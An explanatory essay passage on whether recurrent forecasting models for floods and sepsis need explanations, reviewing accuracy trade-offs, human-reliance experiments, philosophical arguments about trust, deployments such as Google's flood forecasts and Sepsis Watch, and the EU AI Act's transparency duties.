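In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She argued that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data are structured and the variables meaningful, and that being able to read a model helps people find errors in the data and improve the model. De Felice and colleagues also consider the trade-off overstated, but their evidence comes mainly from models of static data and from a language model. They concede that accuracy may fall if the chosen concepts omit something relevant. Developers can add an unconstrained path for the missing information, but information may then bypass the concepts, and this problem is unsolved for time series.

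Su, Kloukinas and d'Avila Garcez (2024) state in *FocusLearn* that interpretable designs generally sacrifice some accuracy. They note that additive models, which give each variable its own small network and add up the outputs, can be far less accurate than deep networks on time series. In FocusLearn, an LSTM with attention selects the variables during training and is then removed, so the finished model is additive and no longer recurrent. Su and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of opaque networks on four tasks.

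An additive model would fit the earlier example poorly. In that example, rain adds 0.72 to the memory on a warm day and 0.08 on a freezing day, and dry days add nothing. If the four combinations of temperature and rain are equally common, the best additive fit gives 0.56 instead of 0.72 for the warm, wet day and −0.16 instead of 0 for the freezing, dry one. No choice of variables removes this error, because the effect of rain depends on temperature.

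Some interpretable recurrent designs appear to lose no accuracy. In the heart failure study, RETAIN scored 0.8705 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A two-layer GRU scored 0.8706 and logistic regression 0.7900. The Temporal Fusion Transformer had losses 7 to 9 per cent lower on average than the next best model in its developers' tests. IMV-LSTM beat every method it was compared with. Its root mean squared error for the output of a solar power plant was 156, against 163 for the next best neural network.

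These results favour the new designs more than they should, because each comes from the design's own developers. RETAIN did much worse when Guo and colleagues tested it on the same solar plant. Its error was 251, compared with 226 for a classical statistical model. Guo and colleagues also left the ordinary LSTM out of their table, so readers can't tell from it how much accuracy is lost by separating the variables.

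RETAIN and the Temporal Fusion Transformer also stay accurate partly because each keeps a recurrent network that its explanation does not cover. In RETAIN this network produces the attention weights, and in the Temporal Fusion Transformer it prepares the attention layer's inputs. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence for Rudin's view, because much of the opaque model remains.

Hybrids are a better test because a hydrologist can read their stores and equations. The hybrids that Baste and colleagues and Bohl and colleagues tested had lower median scores than the LSTM, though well above the conventional model's. But the hybrids did better than the LSTM on design storms and in a warmer period, so the LSTM's lead in ordinary years may not hold for the floods people most need to be warned about.

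## Do explanations help people rely on forecasts when they should?

A duty officer may be able to read every store in a hybrid model and still follow its forecast when it is wrong. Researchers have to test people as well as models to find out whether explanations prevent this.

### Trust, use and appropriate reliance

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the extent to which a model influences someone. Neither is good in itself. A flood agency wants appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

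Suppose an agency receives 100 forecasts, 80 right and 20 wrong. It makes a good decision when it follows a right forecast or overrides a wrong one.

| | Trust (1 to 5) | Right forecasts followed | Wrong forecasts followed | Total followed | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.0 | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68 | 72 |
| Persuasive explanation | 4.0 | 68 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 87 | 69 |
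| Explanation that exposes errors | 3.2 | 70 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 72 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation raises trust and use, but the officers make three fewer good decisions because they now follow almost every wrong forecast. This explanation would come out best in a study that measured only trust, or only how many forecasts officers accepted. Following every forecast would give 80 good decisions, so in the first two rows the officers' own judgement reduces the number of good decisions.

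River levels are rarely just right or wrong, so Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's error with the person's own. Relying on the model is appropriate if it was closer to the truth and counts as over-reliance if it was further away. A common measure of how far someone relied on a model is the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's forecast and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. If an officer expects a river level of 4 metres, sees a forecast of 6 and settles on 5, the weight is 0.5. If the river then reaches 4.9 metres, the model missed by 1.1 and the officer's first estimate by 0.9. Moving halfway towards the model would count as over-reliance, even though the final estimate missed by only 0.1, so it makes sense to report the final error too.

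### Written explanations of forecasts

*The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) tested how the wording of an explanation affects people's acceptance of forecasts from a decision support system (DSS). In the study, 116 business students saw 30 series that looked like stock prices, each with a point forecast, a 95 per cent range and an explanation. The students could keep or change both the point forecast and the range. The explanations were either short or long and worded either confidently or cautiously, and each of the four combinations went to a group of 28 to 30 students.

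The wording made little difference. Each group changed between 41 and 45 per cent of the point forecasts, with no reliable difference between groups. Length and confidence combined had a small effect on how much students changed the ranges. Students who read long, confident explanations changed the width of the range by 13.7 per cent on average, compared with 16.9 per cent for those who read long, cautious ones.

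Every student received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation is better than none. It also tested persuasion more than understanding. The series were artificial and the forecasts came from exponential smoothing, so a sample explanation that attributes a price rise to a government subsidy describes neither a real event nor the forecasting method.

A subgroup of 47 students also rated the explanations. They changed 27 per cent of the point forecasts whose explanations they found helpful and 55 per cent of those whose explanations they found misleading. Their final forecasts had an average error of 16.0 per cent when they found the explanation helpful and 26.6 per cent when they found it misleading. These differences don't prove that helpful explanations improve forecasts. Students may have called an explanation helpful because they already agreed with the forecast,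 and the series whose explanations they called misleading may have been harder to predict.

### Seeing how a simple model works

When a model is simple enough, people can look at the model itself instead of a separate explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and some participants saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Nearly all the predictions were the same for everyone, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

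In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's predictions.

The final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it put a large weight on bathrooms. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who could not. The difference, calculated from the published test statistics, was about 0.2 standard deviations. It was between 0.3 and 0.4 in the second and fourth experiments, but there was no difference in the third, where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model.

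Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a message saying that the apartment was unusual. The message moved their estimates away from the model's inflated price by about a third of a standard deviation, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

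The explanation in these experiments was completely faithful, because the weights were the model, but it did not help people catch the error while they were making a decision. The researchers had used the same weights to work out which apartments the model would misprice. A readable model may therefore be more useful to someone with time to look for faults before it goes into service than to an officer deciding whether to issue a warning.

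### Clinicians and bad advice

Clinicians are more like flood forecasters than online workers are, because they have their own expertise. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study of 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two cases alone and six with advice from a model, and the model was systematically biased in three of those six. About half of the clinicians also saw images explaining the advice.

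| Advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without a model. Yet the explanations contained clear signs of the bias, highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

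Explanations can also make bad advice more harmful. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) found that a model's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants. Nicolson and colleagues cite work on the same task in which explanations of incorrect recommendations led to worse choices.

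In other studies, explanations added little to the influence of the advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour on average, and one with an explanation shifted it by 85. There is no agreed correct dose for these patients, so the study measures how much the AI influenced doctors, not whether they relied on it when they should have.

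Nicolson and colleagues could measure appropriate reliance because they knew the right answers. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions and 14.3 with the explanations. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8 to 69.2 per cent with the explanations. Neither improvement from the explanations was statistically significant, but a study of ten people could easily miss a moderate effect.

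Individual results also differed widely from the averages. One clinician agreed with the model 49 per cent of the time before seeing explanations and 98 per cent after, while another's agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more. Nagendran and colleagues, in contrast, found no relation between doctors' ratings of the explanations and how closely they followed the advice, so an agency should not rely on ratings alone to decide whether explanations work.

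### Recurrent models and early warnings

Few studies have tested people with a recurrent model. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, identify four earlier studies that tested clinicians to compare types of explanation, all using data from a single time point. Their own study used an LSTM that reads a patient's records over time and estimates the risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

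In one study, 39 nurses and physicians reviewed five patient cases with three kinds of explanation for each: an attribution from integrated gradients, a counterfactual, and a rule listing conditions that were enough to trigger an alarm. They rated whether each explanation had increased their trust in the prediction, on a scale from −2 to 2. The averages were 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions also scored highest on self-reported understanding.

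All five patients were at high risk and the model had flagged all of them, so the study can't show whether an explanation would have helped a nurse recognise a false alarm. It provides evidence for the trust column of the flood table but not for the good decisions column.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care clinicians about a tool that predicts early-warning alerts up to eight hours ahead. They showed the clinicians two attribution methods that gave different reasons for the same alert. The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much as long as the alert was accurate. But every alert in the exercise was correct. On a ward, nobody knows in advance whether an alert is correct, so conflicting reasons might be a useful sign that something is wrong.

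People may not look at an explanation unless a prediction surprises them. A clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open one only when the predicted risk differed from their own judgement. An explanation used this way cannot reveal an error that the clinician and the model share. Similarly, if an officer and a network both underestimate a storm, the officer has no reason to open the explanation.

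### Ranges, track records and training

None of these experiments directly compared explanations with uncertainty ranges, records of past accuracy or training. They do offer some indirect evidence.

An uncertainty range can show which forecasts deserve more doubt. Gönül and colleagues gave every student a range, so they could not measure its effect. Nagendran and colleagues gave their doctors no range, and suggest that the doctors might have followed the advice more if they had seen one. That would be an improvement only if the doctors also followed uncertain advice less. A range can also be wrong in the same way as the forecast. A network that cannot predict flows above 60 millimetres per day might give a narrow range just below 60 for a storm that will produce a flow of 120.

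A warning about unusual inputs would be more useful in that storm, and the apartment experiments are direct evidence that it can change people's estimates. For a river model, a simple version would alert the officer whenever the day's rain exceeds anything in the training data. More elaborate versions could flag unusual combinations, such as heavy rain on deep snow.

Showing people a record of past accuracy does not seem to be enough to make them rely on forecasts when they should. Gönül and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which students ignored good advice even though they could see it was outperforming them and they were paid for performance. In the first apartment experiment, participants saw ten of the model's predictions next to the actual prices before the test began, but their own estimates were still less accurate than the model's. An officer also can't tell from a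 single accuracy figure which forecast to doubt. Separate figures for floods and ordinary days would be more informative.

People can also learn from well-chosen examples. Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, developed a method that selects varied and important stretches of a series and shows the model's forecasts beside what happened. They tested it on 103 participants, mostly students, who studied six examples from a model that roughly repeated the latest stock price, then tried to pick that model's forecasts out of three options. Participants who saw examples chosen by the new method were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those who saw examples chosen by an older method. Guessing would give 33 per cent. The difference between the two methods was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

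In interviews, Eini Porat and colleagues also showed three intensive-care clinicians examples from a heart-rate model. One correctly noticed that the model favoured the latest three readings. Such examples could become part of an officer's training, but the study measured whether people recognised a model's behaviour, not whether they relied on it appropriately. The user study in *ProtoTS* (2025), a forecasting model whose explanations use typical patterns, similarly tests comprehension and usability.

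There is even less evidence about training. All participants in the apartment experiments practised before the test, so the effect of practice alone is unknown. Asking officers to write down their own estimate before they see the model's takes little effort and may help, since the harm from visible weights disappeared in the experiment where participants did this. However, this compares separate experiments that also differed in other ways.

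### From experiments to a flood centre

The participants in these studies were students, online workers and clinicians, and none had to manage a river or a power grid. An experienced forecaster might catch errors that they missed. Nagendran and colleagues cite a radiology study in which specialists were considerably better than other doctors at rejecting bad advice, although it still sometimes misled them. They also cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 per cent rejected wrong advice about a skin problem.

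Flood forecasters also work under different conditions from the participants in these experiments. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that written cases leave out how a patient responds to treatment over time. A flood forecaster can watch the gauges upstream and revise a warning, which gives more chances to notice an error. But half of the advice in the study by Jabbour and colleagues came from a biased model, whereas a good flood model may fail badly only once in many years. By then, officers who have seen hundreds of good forecasts may have stopped checking. The experiments are good evidence that an explanation does not automatically protect people from a wrong forecast, but a flood agency can't use them to estimate how large the effect would be among its own staff.

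An agency could measure this by replaying past floods and simulated storms. It would randomly assign officers to see the forecast alone, with an attribution, or with a warning about unusual inputs. Each officer would record an estimate and a decision before and after seeing the forecast. The replays would need both right and wrong forecasts; otherwise, officers could score well by accepting or rejecting every forecast.

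Such a trial would need many decisions. Suppose officers override 40 per cent of wrong forecasts without an explanation and 60 per cent with one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the agency would need about 95 independent decisions on wrong forecasts in each group. Ten officers who each judged ten wrong forecasts would make 100 decisions, but these would provide less information than 100 independent ones, because an officer who is cautious about one forecast tends to be cautious about the others. Several agencies would probably have to run the trial together.

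## Must a forecaster be explained before it is used where safety is at stake?

Flood services and hospitals already use recurrent forecasters, and they did not wait for trials of that kind. Many researchers think they should at least wait for an explanation. Rojat and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that we cannot trust a critical task to a model we cannot understand. Set out in steps, the argument is:

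1. Where safety is at stake, a wrong forecast can cost lives.
2. A good record does not show how a model will behave in conditions outside that record.
3. Only knowing why a model forecasts as it does can reveal when it will fail.
4. Therefore someone must explain the model before anyone relies on it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second has good support, since the accurate Swiss LSTM never forecast more than 60 millimetres per day, however hard it rained. A model's past record proves little about rare events, even if conditions stay the same. Suppose a model gave warning of all 30 floods in its test years. That record can't rule out a miss rate of nearly one in ten, because a model that misses 9.5 per cent of floods would still have a 5 per cent chance of predicting all 30.

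The third premise matters most to the argument, and its weak point is the word "only". Baste and colleagues found the Swiss network's limit by running it on design storms, and examined its gates to learn the cause. Still, knowing that an LSTM's hidden values are bounded gives people a reason to test it on extreme rain. A weaker premise, that understanding a model helps people choose the right tests, is easier to defend, but the conclusion does not follow from it.

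The argument also assumes that people are safer without the model. An agency that rejects an unexplained forecaster will use some other forecast or none, and may then miss more floods.

### What makes trust warranted

Much of the dispute is about what trust is. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines it in relation to a contract, a stated behaviour that the user expects. For a flood model, the contract might be to give two days' warning of nine in ten floods that overtop a town's embankment. A model is trustworthy if it can fulfil the contract, and people trust it if they believe it can and accept the risk of being wrong. By this definition, asking people whether they trust a model in a task with nothing at stake does not measure trust.

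Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Make the model better or worse at keeping the contract.
3. Measure their trust again.

In an exercise, an agency could replace its flood model with a version that misses most large floods. If the agency's officers worked with the new version and still trusted it just as much, their trust was unwarranted and may have come from something else, such as a well-designed screen.

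Warranted trust differs slightly from the appropriate reliance that user experiments try to measure. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. An officer who trusts a good model because its maps are attractive will usually do the right thing, but would also trust a bad model with equally attractive maps.

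Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, which the user must understand correctly and consider sound. An explanation can therefore rightly lower trust, as when a hydrologist learns that a network predicts more flow after a warm day without rain. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, which people can judge from expert opinion, results in use, or test sets. We trust some doctors because they give good reasons and others because their diagnoses have usually been right.

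If extrinsic trust can be warranted, the third premise is false as stated. But the evaluation must be trustworthy too. Jacovi and colleagues require the test cases to resemble the cases in which people will rely on the model, which brings back the problem in the second premise. Good results in ordinary years warrant trust in forecasts for ordinary years, but for an embankment built to withstand a 100-year flood, an agency needs tests that include floods of that size, even if it has to simulate them.

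An explanation can also show where a model is reliable, which an overall score does not. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time, but becomes useful once an explanation shows which kinds of case it usually gets right. A river model might similarly do well on floods from rain and badly on floods from snowmelt. An agency could learn this from an explanation. It could also learn it by scoring the two kinds of flood separately, if someone thought to divide them that way.

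### The case for understanding first

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the best-known defence of understandable models, Rudin (2018) goes further than the argument above. She rejects not only unexplained models but also post hoc explanations, which she argues never match the model perfectly. If an explanation is right nine times in ten, users don't know when it is wrong. Rudin wants developers to build models that people can understand, and she includes models that obey physical constraints, so a hybrid river model would qualify.

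Part of this case concerns information that the model lacks. Judges in the United States use a secret risk score called COMPAS, which does not account for how serious the current crime is. A judge who doesn't know this cannot correct for it. A flood officer may know that debris is blocking a bridge, and can see from the list of inputs that the network has no data on the blockage. But the officer will find it much harder to tell how far to raise the forecast, because they can't see which stored quantity the blockage would change.

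Complicated models are also prone to errors in their inputs. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, about 73 per cent of forms would contain at least one error. A river model that uses 1,825 weather values will almost always receive some wrong ones, but so will a readable model that uses the same data.

Rudin also cites her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in performance, and readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions. This is a strong argument for readable models when accuracy is so similar. In river forecasting, the LSTM's lead over readable models has been larger in ordinary years, so replacing it would make those forecasts less accurate. Rudin allows that some high-stakes task might need an opaque model, but had not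 encountered one.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), by Rudin and David Carlson, describes how Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. Rudin mentions pollution models that reported dangerous air as safe. This shows the harm an opaque model can do, but not that only an explanation could have prevented it, since a comparison with the official measurements would also have exposed the error.

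Hydrologists' demand for right results for the right reasons rests instead on guarantees about how a model behaves. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* notes that some models have such guarantees. In a linear regression, one more millimetre of rain always changes the forecast by the same known amount, and a conceptual model conserves water whatever the weather. An LSTM has neither guarantee, and the paper gives this as one reason why governments still make little use of deep learning for flood forecasts.

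But these guarantees are limited, since a model can conserve water perfectly and still predict that it reaches the river a day late. In the same study, the conceptual model HBV lost more accuracy than the LSTM when the inputs contained small errors. Understanding why a model behaves as it does also does not prove that it is safe. Rojat and colleagues, who firmly call for explanation, concede that most explanation methods cannot establish whether a model is stable or robust.

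### Reliable but unexplained

Medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. The philosopher Alex John London made this central to his 2019 argument against requiring explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they knew how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have led doctors to do harm. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because a theory of how the disease spreads seemed to justify it, until trials showed the theory was wrong. London concludes that where causes are poorly understood, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is readable puts patients at risk.

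Defenders of readable models often cite a study of pneumonia in reply. A model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in the data because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. The pattern was visible in a readable model but would have been hidden in a more accurate neural network. London answers that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on.

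The same thing could happen on a river. Suppose operators always lower a reservoir before heavy rain, so the town below it rarely floods. A network trained on this record will correctly forecast no flood after heavy rain. If the operators start using the forecast to decide whether to lower the reservoir, they may leave it full and flood the town. The network would do very well in tests on past data. An attribution would show that rain has little effect on the forecast, which is easy to accept for a river below a dam. Someone who knew how the operators worked could see the danger without examining the network.

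Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why results alone can justify belief. They call it computational reliabilism. We are justified in believing a model's output if a process that is usually right produced it. They take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. For a river model, these would be:

- verification and validation, such as tests against measured flows
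- robustness analysis, such as small changes to the weather inputs
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts

They also argue that explaining a program with a second program doesn't remove the need for trust, because we then need a reason to believe the second. This is again the question of faithfulness, which deletion tests and planted signals only partly resolve.

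The Swiss LSTM is hard for this theory to account for, because an agency could have checked all four signs and still missed the model's limit unless one of the experts had asked for a test with design storms.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, object that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. In their example, an algorithm learns that people near a toxic factory tend to have severe cancer. The factory closes, but the algorithm keeps giving people in the neighbourhood the more serious diagnosis. Some patients have surgery they don't need, and nobody notices because their cancer doesn't return. They also contrast aspirin, which works the same way every year, with the many algorithms that change as they receive new data.

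A river model with fixed weights can become less accurate when the river changes, for instance after a forest fire. Forecasters have an advantage over doctors here because they can compare every forecast with the measured flow a few days later. An agency can therefore notice a decline quickly in ordinary conditions, though it would still learn very slowly about the model's accuracy in large floods.

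Durán and Jongsma reply in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that their list of signs is open to additions, so an agency could add design storms and warnings about unusual inputs. They also never claimed that a model's reliability determines what to do. A reliable model may show that a premature baby is at high risk of infection, and doctors may still disagree about whether to give antibiotics at once or wait for symptoms. An evacuation raises the same kind of question, because a false alarm also does harm. Durán and Jongsma want people to make such decisions, and they compare the model to an MRI scanner, which doctors use responsibly without fully understanding how it works.

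### False reassurance

Requiring explanations might make people less safe. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to create well-founded trust or reduce bias when a doctor makes a decision about a single patient. They recommend thorough validation instead, and caution against making explanations a requirement. The benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, in which attribution methods did poorly on LSTMs, supports their argument, as does the experiment in which explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

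A rule requiring an explanation with every forecast could therefore lead an agency to display a poor explanation and say it had followed the rule.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanation methods in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. An earlier version of their article, *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), argues that every technology can fail but remains useful if people know how to guard against its failures. For example, researchers have shown how to make SHAP give misleading explanations by exploiting the unrealistic inputs it creates, which is a reason to compute it without such inputs. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand roughly how a system behaves and justify their decisions to others.

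The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, says that explanations can and should help people audit models and catch their flaws. Auditors have time to compare several methods and discard an explanation that fails, unlike an officer with an hour to decide. So one can consistently ask for a model's behaviour to be investigated before use and still object to showing the officer a heat map.

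### Google's flood forecasts

Google's flood forecasting is the largest test of the argument so far. Its earlier system, described in *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (2021), covered large rivers with gauges. It used recent measurements from those gauges as inputs, so it could not forecast floods in the many places without gauges.

*AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023), the preprint of a study that Nearing and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, presents a model meant for those places. The model is an LSTM that predicts a river's daily flow up to seven days ahead. The researchers tested it on gauges whose data they had left out of training, and in further tests they left out whole climate zones and continents. These tests address the second premise directly, because the network had to forecast rivers unlike those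 it had learned from.

They measured how well the model predicted floods of different return periods. A river exceeds its two-year flood once every two years on average. The score, F1, combines precision, the share of predicted floods that happen, with recall, the share of actual floods that the model predicts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

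If a river has ten floods and the model predicts eight, of which six happen, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67. Unlike the NSE, F1 ignores ordinary days, so forecasting low water well doesn't raise it.

The benchmark was GloFAS, the European Union's global flood awareness system, which uses a physical model. Nearing and colleagues found that the LSTM's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the same day, or better. The LSTM also predicted five-year floods at least as accurately as GloFAS predicted one-year floods. GloFAS had an advantage in the comparison, because its scores included rivers and years that its developers had used for calibration. But because GloFAS is a global system, the result does not show that the LSTM would beat a good national service on that country's rivers.

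None of this evidence explains a single forecast. The study came closest with a second model, which used features of each catchment to predict where the forecasts would be reliable. This gives people some idea of when to believe the forecast for a river without a gauge, which is what Jacovi and colleagues mean by trust in a model's correctness. The second model does this without explaining how the LSTM works.

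The system has since grown. Google's *How we’re helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting* describes nearly 250,000 forecast points in 150 countries. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* reports that the river forecasts cover over 2 billion people. It also announces separate forecasts of urban flash floods, up to 24 hours ahead. Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, still give seven days as the longest warning for rivers.

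Google describes the flood conditions shown on its public website, *Flood Hub*, as approximate and tells visitors to check official sources. That advice is sensible where an official service exists, but much of the system's value is in places with hardly any official service.

In Nigeria, residents' knowledge made up for some of the uncertainty. Ya Libnan's *When AI gives families time to escape a flood* (2026), an opinion article, describes how the charity GiveDirectly used flood forecasts, including Google's, to decide when to send money to families along the Niger River in 2024. Residents watched the water level and described how floods usually spread. Between 29 August and 6 October, 3,250 people received early payments, starting with $105 each, and used them to move relatives or build raised platforms for food. The river peaked on 21 October, 15 days after the last of these payments.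 Google's forecasts reach only about half that far ahead, so a Google forecast of the peak cannot have triggered the payments. The case shows that early warning can be useful, but it provides little evidence of how much the LSTM contributed.

If Google had waited for an explanation, people on rivers without gauges would have kept using GloFAS or had no forecasts at all. The tests are good evidence that this would have been worse for the moderate floods they covered, but they don't show how the model behaves in a flood far larger than any in its training data. The Swiss network was limited by its bounded output, which is a reason to check. If the model misses such a flood, people who receive no warning will have no reason to look up the official sources.

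### A sepsis model at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina put a recurrent network to similar use in November 2018, when its emergency department started using Sepsis Watch. A statistical model fills the gaps between a patient's irregular measurements, and the recurrent network then estimates the risk of sepsis. Nurses on the hospital's rapid response team watch the scores, check the records of patients at high risk and call the doctor in charge.

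Sendak and colleagues, who helped develop the tool, described its introduction in *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"* (2020). Before launch, the developers measured the model's accuracy on past records and ran it on live data without showing clinicians the results. They did not make interpretability a condition of use. They focused on defining the problem with the staff, leaving decisions to clinicians and collecting regular feedback. They also wrote a one-page label, like the leaflet in a box of medicine, which gives the model's purpose, its measured performance and when clinicians should not use it. The label makes explicit what Jacovi and colleagues call the contract.

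The need for reasons remained, however. Elish and Watkins, who studied the project, found that nurses did much of the work of making the scores meaningful to doctors. A nurse who calls a doctor about a high score has to say something about the patient, and finds it in the chart. This account may persuade the doctor and be medically sound, but it does not explain the network's score. The arrangement still provides a check, because a second person looks at the patient before anyone acts.

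These accounts show how a hospital can introduce an unexplained model with care, but not that the model saved lives. The evidence is somewhat better for COMPOSER, a sepsis model that uses a neural network without recurrence. After two emergency departments in San Diego introduced it, the death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, according to Boussina and colleagues (2024). The study compared periods before and after the launch, so other changes may have contributed. COMPOSER also gives no score when a patient differs too much from those in its training data, which deals with unfamiliar conditions more directly than an explanation would.

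A simpler model, a sepsis score from the software company Epic that many American hospitals used, had done worse. It was based on a form of logistic regression, which is among the simplest models of this kind. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, it missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all stays. Epic kept the details of the model secret, so the case is not evidence against models that people can read, but it does show that hospitals need to test even a simple model on their own patients.

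### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main safety duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, test the systems and make them suitably accurate and robust. Two of the duties come close to requiring an explanation.

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may become dangerous. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, override it and stop it, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

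An unexplained LSTM could probably satisfy both articles if its provider had tested it thoroughly and described where it fails. The Act does not adopt the argument's conclusion that someone must first find out why the model forecasts as it does. However, a provider that knew its network could not forecast above 60 millimetres per day would have to tell the flood agency.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that an organisation bases on a high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The explanation need not include an attribution or any account of the network's memory.

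The right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and it excludes those listed under critical infrastructure. These are safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act therefore treats forecasters quite differently depending on their use. The table follows a plain reading of the Act that courts have yet to test.

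| Forecaster | High-risk? | Right to an explanation under Article 86? |
|---|---|---|
| Public river-flood warning | Not listed as such | No |
| Electricity demand forecast used only to buy power | Probably not, since it has no safety function | No |
| Forecast that triggers protective action in a power or water network | Yes, if it is a safety component | No, because of the exemption |
| System that sets priorities for sending out emergency services or for emergency patient triage | Yes | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
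| Hospital early-warning software that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Yes, through the rules on products | No, unless it also falls under Annex III |

Surprisingly, a flood forecast for 2 billion people (first row) may fall outside the high-risk rules, even though they cover a small program that protects a pumping station. The forecast's use could still bring it under the Act, for instance if a system used it to decide which streets rescue crews should reach first.

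According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those that count as high-risk through product rules, such as medical devices. Until then, hospital software must still meet existing medical device law.

### American rules on clinical software

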